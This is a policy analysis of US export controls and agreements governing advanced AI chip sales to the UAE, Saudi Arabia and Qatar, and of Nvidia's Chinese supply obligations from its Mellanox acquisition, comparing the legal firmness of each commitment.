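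The companies published only an outline of their agreement. Both agreed to comply with US and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. G42 was to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that G42 also agreed to divest from Huawei so that the partnership could go ahead. Press accounts described audits of G42's compliance, and Chavez reported the financial penalties and London arbitration mentioned earlier. The move to Azure may have mattered more than the penalties, because Microsoft can cut off a cloud customer without waiting for an arbitrator.

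Microsoft had mixed incentives to enforce the agreement strictly. As a shareholder and supplier, it would lose money if the partnership collapsed, and its president, Brad Smith, sat on G42's board. But it also needed licences from BIS for its data centres in the UAE and elsewhere, so covering up a breach by G42 could have cost it far more than $1.5 billion. The second incentive is probably stronger, provided that BIS can find out about a breach.

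Congress could not easily judge any of this because the agreement's text was secret. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in 2024 that the executive branch had not fully briefed lawmakers on the agreement. The secrecy also meant that breaking the agreement would do less damage to G42's reputation.

The agreement gave BIS a reason to approve exports but did not require it to. BIS approved some, and Microsoft later disclosed that licences granted under the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, in the UAE. BIS decided on each licence separately, and the chips went to Microsoft, the American partner, rather than to G42.

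### The May 2025 framework and the reported quota

The two governments made their own arrangement, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, on 15 May 2025, when President Trump was in Abu Dhabi. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), it included a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre, part of a planned 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary, the UAE undertook to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also undertook to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

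The official announcements gave no chip quantities or delivery dates. The framework was non-binding, and its published terms were more specific about what the UAE would do than about what the United States would allow.

The well-known figure of 500,000 chips a year came from press reports. Two days before the announcement, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that American officials were considering letting the UAE buy more than a million leading Nvidia chips, and that it was unclear what security conditions would apply. Reports that week described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building in the UAE.

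The reported quota fits the official plan for the campus. A current Nvidia chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including cooling, so 500,000 of them would need about 1 GW. Deliveries at that rate would have filled the first data centre in a year and the entire campus in five. Officials therefore probably discussed a quota of about that size, but the UAE cannot hold anyone to a number in a draft.

Two months earlier, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual output. The chips would cost far less, about $20 billion a year for 500,000 chips at the earlier hypothetical price of $40,000 each. The pledge was therefore a payment for a wider relationship that included chips.

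Nobody published a starting figure or a list of the investments that would count towards the pledge. The Emirati investment firm MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, had already joined two large American projects. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, MGX helped launch an AI infrastructure fund in September 2024 that could reach $100 billion. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI and the Japanese firm SoftBank in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. If such projects count, the UAE had met part of its pledge before making it. Nobody can therefore measure the UAE's contribution, and either side could later say the other had fallen short.

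### American companies first

Licences were slow to follow the framework. In September 2025 Microsoft received one for Nvidia GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The actual number of chips was much smaller, because each GB300 does the work of several A100s. In October the United States approved further exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to the Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The approval came after the UAE agreed to invest reciprocally in the United States.

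Tying approvals to matching investment splits the deal into instalments, which limits what either side can lose at once, but their risks are still unequal. Once Emirati money is in an American data centre, it stays in the United States, where the government could even freeze it. If Washington stopped chip deliveries, it would risk losing only the investment that had not yet arrived.

G42's own applications were still stuck in negotiations with the Commerce Department. The company told Semafor that it had "gold-standard" security measures to stop chips reaching China and could safely own the most advanced chips as well as house them. These measures make up its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance programme for controlled American technology that covers data-centre security and the screening of the people and customers who use the data centres. The programme is detailed, but G42 designed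 and runs it, so its value to BIS as a security assurance depends on how freely American officials can inspect it.

BIS approved exports to G42 in November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, and a parallel approval for the Saudi company Humain. G42 (2025) welcomed "a pivotal transition from planning to deployment". It said the decision would speed up Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster it is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank.

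The approval was much smaller than the plans. At two kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the Stargate site's planned power capacity. That number of chips is also about a third of one year of G42's reported share of the quota. The approval was again for "up to" that number, which made it a ceiling. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two of the processors, so if the approval counted modules, the ceiling would be twice as high.

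The approval depended on G42 meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. The department said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests some details were still unsettled when it announced the decision. BIS would then monitor compliance. Unlike the Microsoft contract, this arrangement let the US government act directly against G42, by withdrawing the licence.

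| Date | What the UAE side could expect | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A 1 GW data centre within a 5 GW campus; no number of chips | Announcements by both governments |
| May 2025 | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Press reports of a preliminary deal |
| September 2025 | The equivalent of 60,400 A100s, for Microsoft | Disclosure by Microsoft |
| October 2025 | Chips worth billions of dollars, for American companies only | Press reports |
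| November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, for G42 | Statement by the Commerce Department |
| July 2026 | Unlimited chips for approved recipients | Regulation |

### An "ironclad" commitment with a condition

The State Department used stronger language in March 2026, calling US commitments "ironclad" in a note on a meeting between the two governments, but it tied access to "demonstrable security compliance".

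American officials usually reserve the word "ironclad" for military alliances. Using it in public puts some reputation at stake, which the secret terms of the Microsoft agreement could not do, but it has no legal effect. The UAE learns from it how firm the commitment is, but not how many chips it covers or when they will arrive, which a company planning a data centre needs to know.

The condition gives Washington wide discretion. Because compliance must be "demonstrable", the UAE must both guard the chips well and prove that it does, and American officials decide whether the proof is good enough. If they are unsatisfied, they can withhold chips and still call the commitment ironclad, on the grounds that the UAE has not met its side of it.

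A firmer promise would have named a security standard, an auditor acceptable to both sides, and a deadline. If BIS had to decide within 60 days of a clean audit, for example, an outsider could see which government had not kept its commitment. Still, a security condition is hard to object to, because no supplier would promise chips to a partner regardless of what happened to them. The UAE also has more control over its own security than over American politics.

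### The July 2026 rule

Four months later BIS turned the political promise into a regulation. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous licence exceptions in the EAR, and removed it from two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. It also cited trade, the UAE's work on its own export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

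Membership of A:5 means less for the UAE than for other countries in the group. For most military goods, satellites and AI hardware, BIS widened access to licence exceptions, which carry their own conditions. Squire Patton Boggs explained this in correcting press reports that the rule had simply made these goods licence-free for the whole country. BIS also limited the most valuable exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, to recipients on a new list. For AI chips, it similarly kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only shipments in which the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* confirms that everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

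| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
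| Any other company | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | Not applicable |

State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies. Otherwise an Emirati ministry could have extended its privileges to much of the economy. The American companies also get the wider authorisation so they can import items such as thermal imaging cameras to guard their data centres. G42 and Core42 may receive chips at any of their addresses in the UAE, but the approval does not cover sites they run in other countries.

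The rule doesn't limit how many chips a listed company may receive. For G42, the practical limits became Nvidia's output and the electricity supply. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, planned for 2026, would power about 100,000 chips at two kilowatts each, nearly three times as many as the November licence allowed.

Unlisted companies can ask to be added to the list. Within 30 days of a request, the Secretary of Commerce "shall determine" whether to approve it, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must then tell the company within five days and, if the request is approved, start the process of adding it to the list. The word "shall" makes a prompt decision mandatory, but there is no presumption of approval. For Strategic Trade Authorization, BIS says it will consider each company's ability to comply and its compliance record.

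The procedure is faster than ordinary licensing, with its 90-day limit. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review licence applications, also have no stated role in deciding who joins the UAE list. Pentagon officials were among those who doubted that G42 would cut its ties with China, so this change may matter most for companies like G42.

Approved companies remain subject to Part 744 of the EAR, which requires licences based on what goods will be used for or who will use them. An exporter that knows its chips will serve a prohibited military or weapons programme still needs a licence, even if the buyer is on the list. BIS can also add restrictions to Part 744, and these will apply to listed companies without any change to the UAE list.

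In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP across a single data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. If G42 wanted to rent more than that to a Chinese customer, its suppliers would need a licence for the chips despite G42's approved status. Chips already in its data centres would also need a licence before G42 switched them to this use.

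Licence-free access gives BIS a simpler system but removes one of its usual means of control. BIS can no longer attach conditions to each buyer's licence, as it did with the reporting requirements that came with G42's approval in November 2025. The July rule contains no public security standard for G42 or Core42, so any duties specific to them must come from earlier licences, private agreements, or their wish to stay on the list.

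### Becoming American by 6 April 2027

The expiry clause restores some of that control. Under a note to the list, the approval of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". That gave the companies 270 days of licence-free access from the day the rule took effect.

In the preamble, which explains the regulation, BIS wrote that the two companies will have to apply through the 30-day procedure to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. This suggests that becoming U.S. companies would be enough to keep it. But the note in the regulation itself contains no exception for companies that do so, and courts give a regulation's text priority over its preamble. Even if G42 became a U.S. company, it would be wise to get a published notice from BIS before the deadline.

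BIS did not define "U.S. companies" or explain why it chose that date. The phrase could refer to the place of incorporation, the headquarters or the majority owner. A new parent company in Delaware would meet the incorporation test even if the same Emirati owners kept control. Moving the headquarters would match BIS's description of the eight American firms as "U.S.-headquartered". Selling a majority stake to Americans would change the most, because they could then overrule the Emirati shareholders on who may use the chips.

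Bloomberg has reported talks about American ownership. TNW, covering that report, noted that it would be unusual for an American majority owner to control a national champion whose chairman is the UAE president's brother. Such a sale would draw scrutiny in Washington and Abu Dhabi. It might also set a precedent, because other countries' AI companies could face the same choice between national ownership and easy access to chips.

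This is an odd way to fulfil a promise to a foreign partner. If G42 becomes American, the UAE will keep the data centres on its territory, the jobs and the faster service, but an American company will hold the permission. If G42 stays Emirati, it would keep the chips it already had, but for more it would have to apply for another place on the list or go back to ordinary licences. To be sure of an answer by 6 April under the 30-day procedure, it would have to apply by 7 March, and preferably sooner, because BIS set no deadline for adding an applicant to the list after approving it.

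The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention the UAE list or the April deadline among the main changes in its summary of the November 2026 rule. However, the rule exempted American-owned companies, which reflects the same preference for American ownership.

### The security objections

Some critics fear that China will use the chips remotely. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, reported the worry that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. In July this was a serious gap, because American controls had mainly covered the chips themselves and applied less to customers who used them remotely. The November rule closed much of this gap. A Chinese company could still rent capacity below the threshold or conceal its identity by using a firm registered elsewhere, so the UAE's assurances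 now depend heavily on know-your-customer checks.

Concerns about G42's past ties to China are harder to resolve, because an inspector can check whether Huawei servers have left a building but not whether every engineer and business partner has lost touch with former colleagues in China. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Pentagon officials doubted the company would separate completely. G42 can point to two years of audits and negotiations, and to two approvals from BIS, which can see its reports. This record does not prove that the safeguards work. It does show that the officials with the best information were willing to go ahead, although they also had an investment deal to protect.

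Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued at the Aspen Security Forum that the July rule would make AI more secure, and he called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). There is a reasonable case for his view, because a listed company has a valuable permission to lose and the UAE might otherwise buy Chinese equipment that Washington cannot monitor at all. The case would be stronger if outsiders could read the security conditions.

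Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the treatment of MGX and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. CNBC reported that MGX, an investment firm, had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). BIS gave MGX a single sentence in the preamble and did not explain why it singled out the firm, so opponents can argue that the whole rule served private interests.

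The conflict that made the UAE more valuable to Washington has also made its data centres a target, and export rules cannot protect them from missile attacks. Iran has threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, as TNW noted.

### What it would cost Washington to stop

BIS could let G42's approval lapse in April without changing the rest of the list. The eight American companies could go on installing chips in the UAE, and Nvidia could sell them many of the chips that G42 would have bought. Even Stargate UAE might continue if OpenAI or Oracle took delivery of the chips in G42's place. The main drawback would be Emirati anger and perhaps slower investment, so G42 has good reason to take the deadline seriously.

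Cutting off the whole country would hurt American companies far more. Microsoft alone says it will invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42. American data centres there would lose their supply of new chips, and their owners would protest loudly in Washington. These investments are a hostage that the American side has placed in the UAE, and they protect the country's position as a location for data centres much better than they protect any Emirati company's right to own the chips.

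The defence relationship gives Washington another reason not to withdraw access. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the country's growing importance to American strategy towards Iran. A president would hesitate to humiliate such a partner during a confrontation. But good relations did not keep the UAE's purchase of F-35 fighters from stalling, and the UAE would matter less to Washington if the threat from Iran receded.

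Reversing the July rule would hurt the UAE too, because it has gained from the rule. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule also reduces some mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. The committee requires some filings because exporting the American company's technology to the investor's country would need a licence, so wider licence exceptions mean fewer filings. If BIS took the UAE out of Group A:5, Emirati investors could lose this advantage just when Washington wanted them to spend more.

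BIS has listed such a downgrade among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Proof that chips or computing power had reached the Chinese military would probably end G42's access and might end the country's. A new administration could also reverse the rule without such proof, and the MGX controversy would make the reversal easier to defend at home. The April deadline falls well before the next president takes office in January 2029, so the people who made the bargain will decide its first renewal. The ten-year investment pledge, however, runs until 2035.

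The UAE made a comparable trade in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in a binding nuclear agreement with the United States. This time it has no treaty or compensation clause, and its own assurances have made it more dependent. G42 gave up much of its ability to switch suppliers when it removed Huawei equipment and moved to Azure. The UAE's best protection is to hold back part of its promised investment and release it as the chips arrive.

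## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: memoranda, chip quotas and a joint declaration

Saudi Arabia and Qatar want the same chips as the UAE, but BIS has not given their companies the licence-free status it gave G42. Both countries rely on political agreements and on the approvals that the Commerce Department announces under them. Saudi Arabia has a broad promise of access and a small approval. Qatar has been promised a time-limited quota of 300,000 chips. It also belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led group of governments that have promised to try to share AI technology with trusted partners.

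### The Saudi memorandum and Humain's 35,000 chips

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*, the two governments signed an AI memorandum that "gives the Kingdom access to world-leading American systems" while protecting American technology from foreign influence. A memorandum normally creates no legal duty, although "gives" suggests that access had already begun. The White House summarised the memorandum in one sentence that did not mention chips, quantities or dates, and it did not attach the text.

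Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, also signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to their joint statement, *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), it "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", along with data centres, training and investment. The statement does not specify who will supply the chips, how many, or by when. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025) dates the signing to 18 November, the day the White House announced the memorandum, so the partnership and the memorandum may be one document under different names. *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, treats them as separate and dates the partnership to 19 November.

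AI was part of a larger package. Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, which is close to its annual output, and agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. President Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters, and the governments signed documents on defence, nuclear energy and critical minerals. The breadth of the package gives both sides more to lose from a dispute. It also makes it impossible to work out what Saudi Arabia gave in return for access to chips, and so what it could reasonably demand back if deliveries stopped.

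Only the Commerce Department's approval of 19 November 2025 allowed anyone to ship chips. On the same terms as G42, Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. Earlier that day, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which is about 17 times that limit. Elon Musk had also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, which would need about 250,000 chips at two kilowatts each.

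In the AGSI analysis, Robert Mogielnicki gave two possible explanations for the small number. The governments might have privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or Washington might have kept the allotment small to preserve its leverage. Evidence from a year later favours the second explanation. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report of 1 December 2026, still gave the Saudi figure as 35,000. BIS generally keeps individual licences confidential, so it may have issued others, but a large increase for Humain would have been worth announcing.

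Humain's known plans have shrunk to roughly what it is permitted to import. In October 2026 it announced a programme with Nvidia to install about 27,000 GPUs, using up to 84 megawatts. Work was due to start late that year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. This gives Humain some protection, because the customer would lose capacity if BIS stopped the chips and could complain in Washington.

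Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department in January 2026 to publish its security requirements and set a standard time between approval and delivery. Chips lose much of their value when a newer generation appears, so a long delay can hurt a buyer nearly as much as a refusal. Published requirements would also help Humain show that it had kept its side of the deal. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether poor security in Riyadh caused a delay or the US government changed its mind.

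### Qatar's ceiling, end date and split

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department announced a partnership with Qatar on "Super Intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. According to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department "has agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar.

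This promise is weaker than Humain's approval because the department will authorise exports later instead of authorising them now, but stronger because "agreed" means the department made a commitment to another government, covering two years of purchases. If the underlying agreement is legally binding, refusing a proper application might breach it. The department did not say whether it is binding, and mentioned no notice period, compensation or arbitration.

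As with the UAE's reported quota, the words "up to" make the figure a cap on Qatar. Qatar could still cite the published figure if approvals were slow. If BIS had approved only 20,000 chips after a year, the deal would clearly be far behind schedule, whereas Saudi Arabia has no agreed number to support such a complaint. The cap is also high compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a country's basic three-year allocation would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

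The unit used to measure the quota may also help Qatar. Humain's limit is in GB300 equivalents, so a chip that does twice as much work presumably counts as two. Qatar's limit is in "advanced chips", with no reference model. If the department counts physical chips, Qatar can get more computing power from the same quota by buying newer models. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which implies at least $67,000 per chip, so it may already have newer models or complete servers in mind.

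The end date makes it risky for Qatar to wait for those newer models. The department announced the deal with 25 months left, so Qatar would need about 12,000 chips a month to use the whole quota. Unless the two governments agree to carry over the unused part, Washington can reduce what Qatar obtains simply by licensing slowly, and Qatar will have less bargaining power as 2028 runs out.

The quota ends three weeks before the next US president takes office in January 2029. The administration that made the promise therefore has to keep it, but Qatar will have to negotiate again with the next one, perhaps with data centres half full. However, the department agreed to authorise exports through 2028, which could mean that a licence issued in December 2028 would cover deliveries for the usual four years.

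The split leaves Qatar's own company with at most a third of the chips, though this is better than the fifth reported for G42 in the UAE's preliminary deal. QAI already had a programme it could expand. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported in October that QAI was installing advanced GPUs with MEEZA, a Qatari data-centre company.

The other 200,000 chips will arrive only if American companies decide to build or run data centres in Qatar. Eight large American firms can already install unlimited chips in the UAE without a licence, so Qatar must offer them something the UAE lacks, such as cheaper power or better terms. If they come, they'll have a reason to lobby against any halt in licensing, but as in the UAE, their lobbying would mostly protect their own share and not the local company's.

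Dow Jones described these data centres as owned by American companies, but the department described them as "operated" by American companies. The difference could matter to Qatar because a Qatari fund might own the building, and perhaps the chips, while an American company ran them. If the company left, Qatar would keep the hardware but would need another operator acceptable to BIS.

The department named more of the security terms than it had for Humain. They cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Qatar's data centres will have to control who can enter the building or remove a chip, control who can log in from elsewhere, and check who is behind each company that rents computing power. BIS will monitor compliance. However, the department gave only the subjects of the requirements, and an outsider would need the actual standards to judge whether Qatar had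 met them.

Qatar's payment is harder to identify. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the chip deal as a follow-up to a broader economic agreement of May 2025, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or more, including direct investment in the United States. That is more than five times Qatar's annual output. The department did not tie particular investments to particular licences, so no published schedule entitles Qatar to withhold money if chips are late.

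### What the Pax Silica governments promised

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) lists Qatar as a member.

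*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the declaration's full text. The signatories write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the "full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy. Elsewhere they list the parts of the technology supply chain on which they want to cooperate, including software, AI models, computing power and semiconductors, so the promise seems to include chips. All the signatories make this promise, including Japan and South Korea, which produce important parts of the supply chain.

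The pledge to "endeavor" creates no duty to deliver anything. A government that refused a licence could say that it had tried but that security came first. The signatories did not define "trusted partners" or state that signing makes a country one. In the rest of the declaration they affirm, believe, encourage, seek and intend, which are verbs diplomats choose when they want to avoid an obligation. They set no quantities or deadlines, and they needed no withdrawal clause because nothing binds them.

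The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the access clause a "volte-face" from the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that no licensing requirements were attached to it yet. But the declaration didn't remove any existing requirements, and signing it didn't protect a country from new ones. On 15 November 2026, Singapore signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States and eight other governments. The next day, BIS made public its new rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries. Buyers there can apply for licences, so the United States could maintain that it was still endeavouring to provide access.

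The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration were more specific about protection than about access. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they wanted to guard sensitive technologies, including manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups. Qatar, the UAE and Israel signed, but Saudi Arabia did not. The Commerce Department announced Qatar's chip deal eight days after the signing. Signing may have helped Qatar secure chips, but Singapore's experience shows that it can't have been enough.

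Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement that combines a common declaration with separate bilateral agreements between members and Washington. Any firm promise of chips will have to come from the bilateral agreements. Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused but considers it the best available group for the purpose. He also warns that it will be undercut if partners see no clear benefits. This risk gives Washington some reason to provide those benefits, because each member can compare what it has received with what others have received.

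### A licence allows a sale but does not guarantee one

Even a reliable promise from BIS would not guarantee Saudi Arabia or Qatar any chips, because a licence only lifts a legal ban on a sale. Unless a contract binds it, Nvidia may still prefer another customer, deliver late or decline to sell. The governments' language obscures this. Rubio signed a partnership that "encompasses the supply" of semiconductors, which the US government does not make. A Gulf buyer needs BIS to permit the export, Nvidia to allocate the chips, and TSMC to manufacture them.

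Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 exposed this second dependence. He left after revelations about his private life, one of which, Hancock reported, involved a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had personally promoted Nvidia's sales to governments and had his own ties to Gulf leaders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. Soliman thought the relationship was solid because it rested on agreements between governments, though he expected Huang's departure to slow it.

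Those agreements would be little help if Nvidia changed its priorities, because they concern what the US government will permit. As announced, neither the Saudi partnership nor the Qatari deal commits Nvidia to reserve any chips. Huang returned to his post before the end of the month, so the episode did not show how a new chief executive would have treated the Gulf.

The scandal did show that trouble at the supplier can also endanger the US government's permission to export. Members of Congress used it to push for including several chip-control bills, among them the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill. Hancock said the more immediate worry for Gulf governments was that Washington might be reluctant to approve more exports. The Commerce Department nevertheless announced the Qatari deal within two weeks of the resignation, which suggests that its policy did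 not depend on one executive.

A week after the Qatari announcement, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030. Morningstar reported the two deals together, but the Qatari deal is a government's agreement to permit exports, and Qatar still needs a seller to commit chips. The seller itself announced the Israeli plan, which still depends on the US government continuing to allow the sales.

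A buyer can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by signing a purchase contract with fixed quantities, delivery dates and damages for delay, or by using a second supplier. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were already serving Humain's customers. A second supplier helps if Nvidia runs short or loses interest in the Gulf, but not if BIS stops exports, because AMD is subject to the same controls.

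The published terms can be compared directly. "None stated" refers to the announcements and the declaration, since private agreements or licences may contain more.

| Document | Verb | Quantity | Dates | Conditions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi AI memorandum, as summarised by the White House | "gives" access | None stated | Announced November 2025; no end date stated | Protection of US technology from foreign influence | None stated |
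| US–Saudi joint statement | "encompasses" supply | None stated | November 2025; "long-term" | None stated | None stated |
| Humain approval | "has authorized" | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | November 2025; no end date stated | Security and reporting requirements | None stated |
| Qatari deal | "has agreed to authorize" | Up to 300,000 chips: 100,000 for QAI, 200,000 for US-operated data centres | November 2026 through 2028 | Physical and remote access controls; KYC checks; BIS monitoring | None stated |
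| Pax Silica declaration | "will endeavor to provide" | None stated | December 2025; no end date | Access is for "trusted partners" | None stated |

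## Nvidia's sales to China: conditions set by two governments

Nvidia has promised China's government that it will keep supplying the country, and the US government can forbid it to do so. Nvidia made the promise in 2020, when it needed Chinese approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects the chips in a data centre. The United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022. By 2026 Nvidia needed export licences from BIS to sell its chips in China, and its customers needed Beijing's permission to import them.

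### What Nvidia promised in order to buy Mellanox

In March 2019, Nvidia agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox for $6.9 billion. Companies train large AI models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so fast networking can matter nearly as much as fast chips. Because Mellanox had customers in China, the purchase needed approval from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces Chinese competition law. According to Caixin Global's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020), Nvidia had more than 95 per cent of China's GPU market. SAMR feared that the combined company would use its strength in either GPUs or networking equipment to control the market for the other. The review took almost a year, and Nvidia accepted SAMR's conditions on 10 April 2020.

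Under the central condition, an access commitment, Nvidia must keep supplying China with its GPU accelerators, Mellanox's high-speed networking equipment, and related software and accessories, according to a news report reproduced on SemiWiki (2025). It must do so on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. These allow Nvidia to charge a commercial price, but not to quote one customer an absurdly high price to drive it away.

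Other conditions protect customers who want only Nvidia's GPUs or only its networking equipment. *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, Ni's article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, lists several. Nvidia may not force customers to buy the two products together or stop them from using the products separately. It also may not offer worse service, prices or software to customers who buy only one.

SAMR also required Nvidia to let customers, distributors and equipment makers buy and stockpile the products for up to a year. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox*, a law firm's analysis, notes that SAMR had never imposed such a duty before. Because stockpiled chips are already in China, they protect a buyer against a US ban on further shipments, which a promise of future delivery cannot do.

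By the usual account, the duties run for at least six years, to April 2026, after which Nvidia can ask SAMR to lift them but remains bound until SAMR agrees. They may therefore still apply.

Supply duties of this kind are a common condition of Chinese approval for chip mergers. Clifford Chance's *Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China* (2022) lists seven recent decisions that included them, six of which concerned semiconductors. Once China had approved the purchase, it had fulfilled its side of the bargain and could enforce Nvidia's side only through fines and Nvidia's wish to keep selling in China. Whenever the United States banned another chip, Nvidia had fewer Chinese sales to lose, which weakened China's leverage.

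### The 2025 finding and the undisclosed conditions

SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls again. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law by failing to meet the Mellanox conditions. The one-sentence announcement, reported in Chan's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025), did not specify which conditions Nvidia had breached. SAMR planned to investigate further before deciding on penalties, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025).

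The duty to supply is the most likely candidate. heise online's *China* suggested that SAMR might treat Nvidia's compliance with US export bans as discrimination against Chinese customers. Nvidia had told investors that Chinese regulators were looking into this question. If SAMR takes that view, Nvidia must either break American law by shipping the chips or break its Chinese conditions by withholding them. SAMR has not announced that it would excuse Nvidia for refusing sales that Washington had forbidden.

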